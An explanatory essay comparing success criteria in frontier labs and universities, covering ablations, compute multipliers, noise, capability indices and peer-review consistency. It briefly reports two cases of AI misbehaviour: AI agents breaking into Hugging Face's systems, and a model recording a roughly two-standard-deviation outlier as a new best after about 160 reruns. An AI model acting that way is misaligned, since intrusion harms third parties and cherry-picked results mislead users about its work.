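# Model improvement and publishable novelty as measures of successful AI research

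## What counts as successful AI research in a frontier lab, and what in a university?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their researchers and university researchers often study the same systems with the same tools, but the two groups judge success differently. In a frontier lab, research succeeds when it improves the lab's next model, while in a university it succeeds when independent experts agree that it is correct and new. A result can meet either standard without meeting the other, and this difference matters more now that AI systems do part of the research themselves.

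### Training, measuring and reviewing

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its main component is a neural network, which consists of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Nobody sets these strengths, called weights, by hand. During training, the model makes a prediction, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and the cycle repeats over an enormous body of text.

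The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, divides model training into stages. Developers first pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then fine-tune it on smaller datasets chosen for a purpose. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposed catalogue of AI research tasks, points out that real training is much less orderly than this sequence.

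Developers track a model's progress mainly through training loss and benchmark scores. Training loss measures how badly the model predicts the text it is learning from, so lower is better. It is calculated at every step of training, but it can mislead. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of how it trains its openly available models, notes that a model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on ordinary web pages because the next word in Wikipedia is easier to predict, though the model is not necessarily more capable. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. GSM8K tests models on about 1,300 school mathematics problems, and HumanEval on 164 short programming exercises. Labs also keep private benchmarks. An internal metric is any number a lab uses to compare versions of its own models, whether a loss or a private benchmark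 score.

To learn whether a change helps, researchers run an ablation, a pair of training runs that differ only in that change. If two things change at once and the score rises, they can't tell which one caused it. Ablations are usually small. When Hugging Face was preparing SmolLM3, it ran many of its ablations on a model with one billion weights, trained on 45 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each run took about a day and a half on eight chips. SmolLM3 itself has three billion weights and was trained on 11 trillion tokens.

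Authors submit papers for peer review to a journal or, more often in machine learning, to a conference, which sends them to other researchers in the field. ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, gave reviewers about three weeks to read papers and write reviews for its 2026 edition. Authors then had three weeks to respond and revise, after which each reviewer made a recommendation to the area chair, the senior researcher overseeing the paper's review.

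### The two criteria

Frontier labs and universities do AI research in much the same way, but they judge the results differently. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) spoke to eight researchers from industry, nonprofits and universities, who described a common cycle of forming a hypothesis, running experiments, studying the results and starting again.

A change passes the *improvement criterion* if the next model is better with it than without it, using the same amount of computing. Researchers test this with ablations, so that a change doesn't get credit for gains from, say, a better dataset introduced the same month. Almost any model improves with more computing, so a new method that needs twice the chips should be compared with the old method given twice the chips. Researchers often state the result as a compute multiplier, meaning how many times as much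 computing the old method would need to match the new one.

Hugging Face is not a frontier lab, but it has published what frontier labs mostly keep private. Its working rule is never to change anything without a test that shows the change helps. A change can help by improving performance on the capabilities the team cares about. It can also help by increasing speed, reducing memory use or making training more stable, provided that any drop in performance stays within a limit the team has accepted.

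A frontier lab's own staff judge whether a change improves the model, both before and during the work on a new one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes much of AI research as an effort to get an improvement into one of the company's core models, and adds that people still judge which results to pursue and whether to scale a system up. These judgments determine whether a change goes into the next large training run, and the staff do not have to convince anyone outside the lab. Who had the idea, and when, does not matter, so a trick that everyone has known for ten years counts as much as a discovery with the same effect.

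A paper passes the *novelty criterion* if independent reviewers judge that it adds something correct and new to the literature. ICLR asks its reviewers to determine whether a submission will "bring sufficient value to the community and contribute new ..." NeurIPS, another large conference, asks its reviewers about quality, clarity, significance and originality, and AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, has them rate soundness, significance and novelty separately. A new result should therefore fail if it is wrong or trivial. Of these requirements, only novelty has no counterpart in a frontier lab.

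New here means not already published by someone else. In one of the sample reviews that ICLR offers as a model, the reviewer likes the paper but suspects that one of its theorems already appears in earlier work, and asks whether the theorem extends that work. That question would hardly matter to a lab deciding whether to use the method.

Reviewers judge research after it has been written up, and they usually have no stake in using the result. Their verdict decides whether a conference accepts the paper, and accepted papers weigh heavily in university hiring and grant decisions. The pressure to publish falls especially on young researchers. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, doctoral students generally carry out academic research under faculty supervision, and federal money has paid for most of it in the United States. A student who has saved a company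 a lot of money but published nothing has little to show a university hiring committee.

### Two invented examples

Imagine a lab that changes its learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step, and the schedule varies it over a run, typically with a short rise at the start and a decline later. Among the published models that Hugging Face compares, some lower the rate along a smooth curve, some lower it in abrupt steps, and some hold it level for most of the run and drop it at the end. Suppose the lab has always used the smooth curve. It tries one of the others, which it found in a paper several years old, and reaches the same model quality with 10% less training compute.

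This familiar schedule is a success by the improvement criterion. The old method would need 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times the compute to match it, and saving a tenth of the training bill is worthwhile when a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. A paper on the schedule would probably fail, because the schedule is already in the literature and, we assume, so is the finding that it saves compute.

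That stipulation is needed because the conferences do not require a new method. NeurIPS tells reviewers that originality can come from new insight into existing methods or from a demonstrated gain in efficiency. If the lab had been the first to show or explain the saving, it might well have had a paper. The result with the familiar schedule is useful to the lab but not publishable, because other people already knew it.

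Suppose a university group designs a new neural network architecture that is elegant and mathematically sound, and that gives a modest gain in experiments on small models. A conference accepts the paper. A frontier lab then trains a large model with and without this architecture and finds no difference. The research meets the novelty criterion but not the improvement criterion.

Something similar has happened many times. In *Academic Research Does Not Exist To Serve Industry*, Raffel (2026) recalls an earlier study in which his group reimplemented published improvements to the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Most of them brought no benefit in the new implementation. Two exceptions that have lasted are mixtures of experts, in which only part of the network works on any given token, and SwiGLU, a modification of the network's internal layers. Most of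 the ideas in that study failed when moved to different code, whereas the invented architecture fails in a larger model, but a lab would drop the idea in either case.

The reviewers of the admired architecture did not make a mistake by their own standard. ICLR explicitly states that a paper should not be rejected solely because it falls short of the best existing results. A paper may explain why networks behave as they do, or help the many people who train only small models, and the lab's null result does not diminish either contribution.

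### Where the contrast is too clean

Some of what labs publish has no obvious bearing on the next model. In August and September 2026, OpenAI released ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and then a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. This work demonstrates what a model can do and may guide later training, but its value as mathematics depends on whether it is correct and new, as it would if a professor had produced it. Labs also pursue ideas whose benefits are years away. Anthropic tells job applicants that it values impact, meaning long-term progress towards "steerable, trustworthy AI", over smaller and more specific puzzles. This resembles the improvement criterion, except that no single ablation measures such progress.

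A gain on the metrics is not always enough. In the summer of 2026, after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It has since required stronger evidence throughout training of aligned behaviour, which roughly means that a model does what its developers intend. A lab may therefore delay or drop a change on safety grounds even if it improves every benchmark. Product needs can also outweigh the metrics, as when a company with millions of users prefers a slightly weaker model that answers twice as fast.

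Many university papers report little more than a gain on a benchmark. ICLR's reassurance to reviewers about state-of-the-art results suggests that reviewers often ask for them. Some academics say they want to improve frontier models, but they can struggle to do it with the computing power they have. Ross Taylor, an AI researcher, told Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, that most open research on reasoning models since early 2025 had been unhelpful for lack of compute, and that the best of it was simple tweaks to an existing training algorithm. He was judging the work by whether it helped improve models. Raffel objects to judging academic research as a whole this way. He doesn't object to colleagues trying to improve frontier models, but says that much of his own lab's work has followed the principle of *not* being useful to industry. One of his projects tries to let scattered communities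 build powerful models together without a large company.

Universities also send people to industry and receive money from it. According to Communications of the ACM, 870 of the 1,883 people who took doctorates in US computer science departments in 2023 went to industry, which is nearly half of those trained under the novelty criterion. The president of the US National Academy of Sciences urged researchers in her last annual address to adapt to a far larger role for industry and foundations in paying for academic work, according to *The Industrialization of Academic Research* (2026), a post on the long-running theory blog Computational Complexity. The blogger fears that this shift will threaten the independence of universities.

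For these reasons, it is safer to tie the criteria to particular decisions than to labs or universities. People apply the improvement criterion when choosing what goes into a training run and the novelty criterion when choosing what goes into a conference programme. The same researcher may face both criteria in one week.

### Why the criterion matters for automation

An AI system that does research can get better at it by learning. For example, reinforcement learning makes the kinds of attempts that earned a reward more likely in future. The system can also search, producing many candidate solutions and keeping those that score best. Both methods need a verifier, which is a way to tell which attempts succeeded. A verifier can be a program, a measurement, a proof checker or a human judge.

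Researchers can test whether the familiar schedule improves the model by training with and without it and comparing the losses and benchmark scores. This may take days of computing, but the result is a number that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Judging a paper on the admired architecture requires reviewers to read it, compare it with similar work and decide whether it adds enough. A system that needed a thousand such judgments to learn from would have to wait a long time or use a substitute for the reviewers.

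Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found a similar divide when they interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Those in frontier labs were more inclined than the academics to see a clear path to automated research. One professor, however, saw no obstacle, and pictured the job as an enormous search through the settings that govern how a model trains. A doctoral student doubted that the models available then could produce ground-breaking ideas, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will be ground-breaking. Two participants thought the bottleneck was validation, because generating ideas is easy but telling good ones from bad is hard.

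Lab research may still be hard to automate even though its results are measured by a number. One researcher in Owen's interviews imagined giving an agent a model that scores 75% on some test and telling it to reach 80% by any means. The researcher expected such tasks to be harder to automate than well-specified ones, because the agent would have to work out what to try. Much of the daily work has no such target. Epoch AI contrasts typical test tasks with a researcher's actual situation, which can mean coordinating five projects over a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success or failure. The improvement criterion determines whether a finished change should go into the model, but it is much less useful for choosing which few of hundreds of possible changes to test in an ablation.

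## How does a lab find out whether a change improves its next model?

Many people work on an idea at OpenAI before it becomes part of a core model. According to a description OpenAI published in September 2026, researchers design the improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge successful ideas into a core training run. A failure at any of these steps can delay the others.

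OpenAI classifies its researchers' work using the catalogue that Epoch AI proposed in June 2026, which groups more than sixty tasks into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The "run" phase includes watching each training run and fixing it when it goes wrong, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping finished models available to users. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work more coarsely, into research and engineering, and would put most of these "run" tasks under engineering.

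Frontier labs rarely let outsiders follow a single change through this process. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The detailed descriptions come from developers who release their models openly. Besides Hugging Face, these include the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which documented its models in *Olmo 3* (2025), and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which documented a model with about a trillion weights in *Kimi K2* (2025). They have smaller budgets than the frontier labs but face the same problem of choosing changes for a run they can afford only once.

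### The proposal and the first ablation

A proposal may start with a published paper, an odd result in an earlier experiment or a colleague's hunch. Owen's full write-up of his interviews, *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), reports that high-level planning and new ideas take up relatively little of researchers' time but are crucial to a project's productivity. One of the five researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) thought that the value of experiments probably follows a power law, with a few worth far more than all the others. If so, a lab can run flawless ablations and still make little progress because it tests the wrong changes.

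The first ablation is small because most proposals fail, and a small test wastes fewer resources. For the test to be fair, the old and new methods need comparable tuning as well as equal data and computing. If the researcher spends a week tuning the learning rate for the new method and leaves the old one on its default settings, the ablation partly measures the effect of the tuning.

The result is easiest to use as a compute multiplier. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the idea with a graph of a model's capabilities against its training compute. The line rises because more compute gives a better model. A better method, such as a stricter filter for the training data, shifts the whole line to the left because each level of capability now takes less compute. The multiplier is the size of that shift, and it was about 1.11 for the invented lab's new learning-rate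 schedule. That lab could use the saved compute for a longer run and get a better model for the same money.

*Kimi K2* reports some actual compute multipliers. The model is a mixture of experts, and Moonshot's team tested how many inactive experts were worth having by keeping the number of active experts fixed and raising the total. To reach the same loss, a design with one expert in 8 active needed 1.69 times as much compute as a design with one in 48 active, while a design with one in 32 active needed only 1.15 times as much. Most of the savings had been achieved by one in 32, and each further increase in the total makes the model harder to spread across chips.

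The same calculation can be applied to whole models. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the progress between two models in "effective compute" as the factor by which a developer would have had to increase its computing to match the stronger model without any new algorithms. That factor combines the effects of hundreds of changes.

### Telling a small gain from luck

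If a lab trains the same model twice, with different random starting weights and the data in a different order, the two losses will differ slightly. The lab therefore needs to know how the drop in loss it expects from the new schedule compares with this difference.

Loss never falls to zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The part of it above the unavoidable floor is the reducible loss. Suppose that it falls as a power of the computing used:

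reducible loss = A × C^(−0.05)

Here C is the amount of computing and A is a constant. With its multiplier rounded down to 1.1, the new schedule is like having 1.1 times the computing. This multiplies the reducible loss by 1.1^(−0.05), or about 0.9952, so the loss falls by about 0.48%. A change that saves roughly a tenth of the training bill therefore lowers the loss in the ablation by less than half a percent.

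Suppose also that the losses of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.2%, a figure invented for the example. If the lab does one run with the change and one without, the standard error of the difference is 0.2% × √2, or 0.28%, because both losses vary. The expected gain is then 1.7 standard errors. With four runs of each kind, the standard error halves and the expected gain is 3.4 standard errors.

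| Runs per arm | Standard error of the difference | Expected gain, in standard errors | Chance that a useless change looks this good | Chance that the real gain clears two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28% | 1.7 | 4.6% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.20% | 2.4 | 0.9% | 65% |
| 4 | 0.14% | 3.4 | 0.04% | 91% |

As the last column shows, a lab that runs each arm once and requires a gain of two standard errors will reject this good schedule more than half the time.

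Running every test four times takes four times the computing, so a lab can do better by testing many proposals roughly and then retesting only the apparent winners. Suppose it has enough computing for 400 small runs, and one proposal in ten is a real gain of this size. If it tests 200 proposals with one run per arm, about 7 or 8 of the 20 real gains will exceed two standard errors, along with about 4 of the 180 useless changes. If it instead tests 50 proposals with four runs per arm, it will find 4 or 5 real gains and 1 useless change. About a third of the apparent winners from the broader search are useless, but the lab can retest all dozen or so with four fresh runs per arm. This takes about a hundred more runs, keeps nearly all the real gains and removes nearly all the useless changes.

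The second round has to use fresh runs, because reusing the first round's runs would carry over any lucky results. Anthropic gives an example in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports its tests of that model. A user had asked the model to make a piece of code faster. At the end of the work, the model made about 160 further measurements, mostly by rerunning identical code. It wrote in its notes that the stable median was about 7.58 microseconds, yet it recorded one reading of 7.473 as a new best. Anthropic describes that reading as an outlier of about two standard deviations. If the readings follow a bell curve, 160 repetitions should produce three or four that low by chance. A researcher who keeps trying random seeds until the new method wins makes the same mistake.

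Benchmark scores are noisier than loss. A model that solves 80% of HumanEval's 164 exercises has a standard error of about 3 percentage points from the choice of exercises alone. Comparing two models on the same exercises cancels some of that error, but a one-point gain is still very weak evidence that the change helped. Small models also do no better than guessing on hard questions, so a useful change may not move their scores at all. For its early tests, Ai2's Olmo team measured how much probability the model gives to the correct answer, which can rise long before the model starts to choose that answer.

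Heineman and colleagues at Ai2 studied the problem in *Signal and Noise* (2025), using 30 benchmarks and 375 models. They define a benchmark's signal as how far apart it places better and worse models, and its noise as how much a model's score varies between checkpoints, the copies saved during training. Benchmarks with a higher ratio of signal to noise were better at predicting whether the winner between two small models would also win at a larger size. Averaging the scores of several checkpoints helped, as did dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark, and neither requires extra training runs. Both methods only address noise, though, and a benchmark with little noise can still measure something the lab doesn't care about.

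### Larger models and extrapolation

Researchers test the surviving changes in larger models, usually several of increasing size. For each change, they fit one curve to the results with it and another to the results without it. If the multiplier stays at 1.1 at every size, they have some reason to expect 1.1 in the main run. But the multiplier may also change with size. Suppose a change has a multiplier of 1.5 in the smallest test, 1.3 with ten times the computing and 1.13 with a hundred times. Each tenfold step divides the multiplier by about 1.15. If that continues, the multiplier will be just below 1 at a thousand times the computing, and the change will do slight harm even though it helped in every test.

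Loss suits this kind of forecasting because it changes smoothly with scale. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. The forecast still assumes that the trend from the small models continues at larger scales, and the gains from many published methods shrink as models grow.

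Small-scale tests can also lead a lab to reject a good idea, and this error is harder to notice because the lab would probably never learn what it had missed. One of Forethought's interviewees pointed out that some techniques work only at large scale. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, might not improve OpenAI's early language models GPT-1 or GPT-2, even though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. As a partial remedy, the interviewee suggested looking for the smallest size that still gives most of the information, but nobody knows that size for a truly new idea.

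Larger tests also reveal when training becomes unstable. Moonshot wanted to train Kimi K2 with Muon, an optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) that gets more out of each token than the usual one. In a trial model with 53 billion weights, some values inside the attention layers, which relate each word to the others, grew past 1,000. Values that large can ruin a training run. The team added a step that shrinks the responsible weights whenever the values get too large. They checked on smaller models that the fix did no harm, then trained the full model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in loss.

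### Testing changes together

If ten changes each had a multiplier of 1.1 and didn't affect one another, their combined multiplier would be 1.1^10, or about 2.6. In practice, changes often interact. Two changes may fix the same weakness, so that the second adds almost nothing once the lab has adopted the first. Or a new optimiser may need a different learning rate, so that the schedule that performed best in last month's ablation no longer works well.

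Testing every combination of ten changes is impractical, because there are 1,024 of them. A lab can instead train one model with all ten changes and ten more that each leave out one, for eleven runs in all. Comparing these models shows what each change adds to the others. The comparison can still mislead when two changes do the same job, because the model seems no worse when either one is removed.

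Ai2 used a two-level procedure to choose data for the later part of Olmo 3's training, when the model trains on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text. Team members first tested individual datasets in short runs, comparing each with a baseline of ordinary web text. The team then combined the datasets that helped and tested the mixture in much longer runs of 100 billion tokens. The short runs let many people work in parallel, and the long runs showed whether datasets that helped individually also worked well together.

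A lab may leave a change out of its model even after tests confirm the gain. Moonshot's team found that doubling the number of attention heads, the units that relate words to one another, lowered Kimi K2's loss by 0.5% to 1.2%. But it would have raised the computing needed to run the model on very long inputs by 83%, so they kept the smaller number. A comparison at equal computing therefore has to include the computing used to run the model as well as to train it. The right balance between the two depends on how many people will use the model and for what, which an ablation doesn't measure.

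### The main run

By the time of the main run, every ingredient in the lab's recipe has passed some test, but the run can still go wrong in ways the tests couldn't have revealed. Hugging Face had trained SmolLM3 on about a trillion tokens when the team noticed that it was doing worse than it should, compared with their previous, smaller model at the same stage. A bug in how the software divided the model among chips had made parts of the network start from the same random numbers instead of different ones. The small ablation models had each fitted on a single chip, so they were never divided and the bug never appeared. The team fixed it and restarted the training from the beginning.

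The testing itself took a lot of compute. Hugging Face reported 276,480 chip-hours for the main run and 161,280, or 58% as much, for ablations and debugging. The model had only three billion weights, so the team could have repeated the main run if it had to. A frontier lab can't repeat a run that occupies tens of thousands of chips for months.

So the lab has no second full-size model that differs only in using the old schedule. It can see whether the new model is better than the last one, but that difference reflects all the changes together, along with any increase in computing and data. Its beliefs about the schedule rest on the smaller ablations and the extrapolation. A lab almost always applies the improvement criterion to small models and infers from them whether a change improves the next model.

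### Measuring the finished model

Pre-training loss is the most direct measure of the finished network. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress in AI comes mostly from training better predictors of text, and that developers should compare them by perplexity, another way of expressing the loss. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and with the article OpenAI released its own figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. It had tested them all on the same internal code, which it had kept out of their training data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fixed test like this lets a company compare its own models over the years, at least on how well they predict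 its code.

Kaplan objects that pre-training loss misses everything a model gains afterwards from reinforcement learning, so a lab that judged its reinforcement learning by this loss would conclude that the work had achieved nothing. His figures appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index and GPT-4o scores 127. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but o3 scores higher on the index (149 against 137).

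A capability index tries to cover the whole model by combining many benchmarks into one score. An average won't do, because models take different benchmarks, and 60% on a hard one may be worth more than 95% on an easy one. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts the results on a common scale. The method comes from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had answered different questions. In its basic form, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

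score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A program searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should get 50%. If D is 140 and a is 0.1, a model at 151 should get 75%. One at 180 should get about 98% and one at 190 about 99%, so this benchmark barely separates those two.

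The Anthropic ECI, or AECI, is Anthropic's version of this index, and its main addition is private data. The version in the Mythos Preview card covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Few models have taken both the internal and the public tests, so the two sets are only weakly linked, and Anthropic warns that its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. To estimate the uncertainty, Anthropic fitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and looked at how much the scores changed.

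They moved a lot for Mythos Preview. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for it, and easy benchmarks can't place a strong model precisely, just as the benchmark in the example can't separate 180 from 190. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could raise or lower the model's score. Conclusions about trends are even more fragile. Anthropic's estimate of how much its progress had sped up ranged from a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models it chose as the turning point. Epoch AI has since rebuilt the public index on a Bayesian model. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified estimates of the uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models.

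A point on the scale has no natural meaning, but the trend across past models gives a rough way to convert points into time. A reader's comment on the forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.7. The company's best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 points a year, so one point is worth nearly four weeks of progress. Opus 4.7 scored about one point above that trend, within the error bars. Anthropic has also used the index as a proxy for whether a new model is much more advanced than earlier ones, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on its September 2026 models. The index is reasonable evidence of a difference that large, but not of whether the new learning-rate schedule was a good idea, because the effect of one such change would be too small to detect within the error bars.

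### Computing as the limit on experiments

Each safeguard in this procedure, whether a repeated run, a larger test model or a trial of the full package, uses computing that the lab could have devoted to another idea. Most of Forethought's interviewees, all current or former employees of leading AI companies, said the main constraint on faster progress was the time experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. Forethought had asked them to imagine that every employee had 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, for 900 times as much thinking in total, while computing kept growing at its usual rate. They guessed that progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster, and stressed how unsure they were.

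The answers that five people from Forethought's own professional circle gave to a hypothetical question in March 2024 are weak evidence, but Anthropic's figures from two years later support the same conclusion. Its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without any AI. Anthropic calculated that this would speed up its overall progress by less than a factor of two, partly because promising ideas still need testing at scale. It thought that doubling the pace would require a productivity boost roughly ten times larger. Anthropic's estimates rely on its employees' impressions, and the formula linking productivity to progress is uncertain.

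In August 2026, new security rules at OpenAI restricted work on its most advanced class of models, called Astra, and the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59.2% in a week. The number assigned to the same kind of work on other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments ready. OpenAI also reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record that month. Its use of coding agents had grown, but so had its supply of computing, and the figures don't separate the two causes. Outsiders could judge this better if they knew how labs divide their chips between experiments, main runs and customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate their computing.

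Forethought's interviewees disagreed about how much more a lab could learn from the same chips. Some expected large gains from better planning: stopping hopeless runs early, watching every experiment closely, and avoiding experiments that turn out to answer a misguided question. Small experiments would benefit most, because the time needed to write the code usually costs more than the computing. Another interviewee expected little gain, arguing that many researchers already choose their experiments well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone can get at choosing them.

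## How does peer review decide whether a paper is new enough, and how consistently?

A conference normally reviews each paper once and never learns what other reviewers would have decided, whereas a lab that doubts an ablation can train both models again. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS sent a sample of papers to two separate committees. Both times, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

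### From submission to decision

For the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in the field, authors submitted their papers anonymously. Reviewers looked through the abstracts and bid for the papers they wanted, and the organisers used the bids to help assign them. Reviewers then had four weeks to read the papers and write their reviews. They graded each paper from 1 to 4 on soundness, presentation, significance and originality. They also recommended a decision, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5.

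The authors then replied. Each reviewer could follow up once, and the authors could answer once more. Reviewers had to explain in writing whether the reply had changed their view. They could also discuss the paper privately with the area chair, who wrote a summary and recommended a decision. Senior area chairs reviewed borderline papers and tried to keep decisions consistent, and the four programme chairs made the final decisions. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML 2026 had 17,886 reviewers and 1,728 area chairs, and accepted 6,552 of its 24,661 submissions, or 26.6%. Some of the reviewers were there because ICML requires qualified authors to review.

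Chairs can overrule the reviewers' scores, but their decisions usually follow them closely. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) fitted a formula to the decisions on 28,476 ICLR papers, using only the average score, the spread of the scores and the year. Given a random accepted paper and a random rejected one, the formula ranks the accepted one higher about 93% of the time.

### What counts as new

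A paper can be new in several ways. The admired architecture is a new method. The first evidence that the familiar schedule saves compute would have been a new finding, and a convincing account of why it does would be a new explanation. A paper can also combine known techniques in a way nobody has tried, or prove a known theorem under weaker assumptions.

Combinations of published ideas are probably the hardest to judge, because the reviewer has to decide whether joining them was obvious. ICML therefore wants authors to explain the reasoning behind the combination. NeurIPS sets a stricter standard for negative results, which have to contradict a widely held belief. Its own example is a proof that a linear classifier, which separates two groups of data with a straight line, can't separate groups divided by a curve. Such a proof could be correct, clear and important, but it wouldn't meet the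 standard because nobody would be surprised by the result.

ICLR says outright that a paper doesn't need the best score on a benchmark. At NeurIPS, theoretical papers need no experiments, and their algorithms don't have to outperform the best existing models. ICML asks reviewers to consider whether even a modest improvement could open up new directions or be useful in practice. It also separates soundness from impact, so a small contribution can earn full marks for soundness, and an exciting idea doesn't make up for a weak experiment.

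Whether a paper is new depends on its date. A paper on the familiar schedule would have had a chance in the year the schedule was first published. Conferences also need a rule for work that appears at nearly the same time. For its deadline of 24 September 2025, ICLR did not require authors to compare their work with anything published on or after 24 July, or with preprints of any age, which are papers posted online without peer review. ICML also has a two-month window, but it counts from the day the earlier work became public, and whether authors should discuss a preprint depends on judgment and the customs of the subfield. A paper that repeats a result from a six-month-old preprint could therefore pass at ICLR and fail at ICML.

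For 2026, ICML began counting an author's other submissions to the conference as prior work. Related submissions must cite and discuss each other. The organisers wanted to stop people from splitting one idea across many papers, a problem they think generative AI has made worse.

Reviewers' judgments of novelty also depend on what they have read. A reviewer who chooses 4 out of 5 on ICML's confidence scale acknowledges a small chance of not knowing some of the related work. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, some papers got different decisions because only one of the two committees reviewing them had noticed very similar earlier work.

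### Two committees for the same paper

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the experiment they ran as programme chairs of NeurIPS 2014. They divided the reviewers into two committees at random, and divided the area chairs by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise. The committees independently reviewed the same 170 papers, chosen at random from the 1,678 submissions, and 166 papers completed the process. Authors replied separately to each committee, and the conference accepted a paper if either committee recommended it.

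The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment when the conference was more than five times as large, and reported it in Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They gave each copy of a paper its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair, and told none of them that a second copy existed. 882 of the duplicated papers were still under consideration when the authors received their reviews.

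| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accept | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepts | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepts | 101 | 580 |
| Average acceptance rate, a | 26.2% | 22.7% |
| Disagreement rate, d | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement between random committees, 2a(1 − a) | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejects, d/(2a) | 49.4% | 50.6% |
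| The same share for random committees, 1 − a | 73.8% | 77.3% |

The formula d/(2a) connects the two ways of stating the result. If both committees accept the same number of papers, the number that only the first accepts equals the number that only the second accepts. Each group is half the disagreements, or d/2 of all papers. Dividing by a, the share that the first committee accepts, gives d/(2a). Out of 1,000 papers at the 2021 rates, each committee would accept 227 and they would disagree on 230. The second committee would reject 115 of the first committee's 227, or about half.

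If two committees accepted each paper at random, independently and with probability a, they would disagree on 2a(1 − a) of the papers, and the second would reject a share 1 − a of those the first had accepted. The real committees disagreed on a share d of the papers, which is about a third lower than the random rate. The improvement is the same on both measures, because the ratio of the real figure to the random one is d/(2a(1 − a)) in each case.

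About half of accepted papers would change with a different committee, while the disagreement rate is only 23%, because most papers are rejected by both committees. Those shared rejections count as agreements in the disagreement rate but don't affect the share of accepted papers that would change. In 2021, a paper accepted by one committee had a 49% chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 15% for a rejected paper, so a single decision is informative but far from conclusive.

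The 2014 figure is rough because each committee accepted only about 40 papers. Cortes and Lawrence calculate that the true share of accepted papers that would change could be anywhere from under 40% to about 60%. The 2021 experiment is more precise, but its 23% figure counts the 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the reviews as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6%. However, for 50 papers, authors replied only on the copy with the higher average score, which may have created some disagreement that ordinary review would not.

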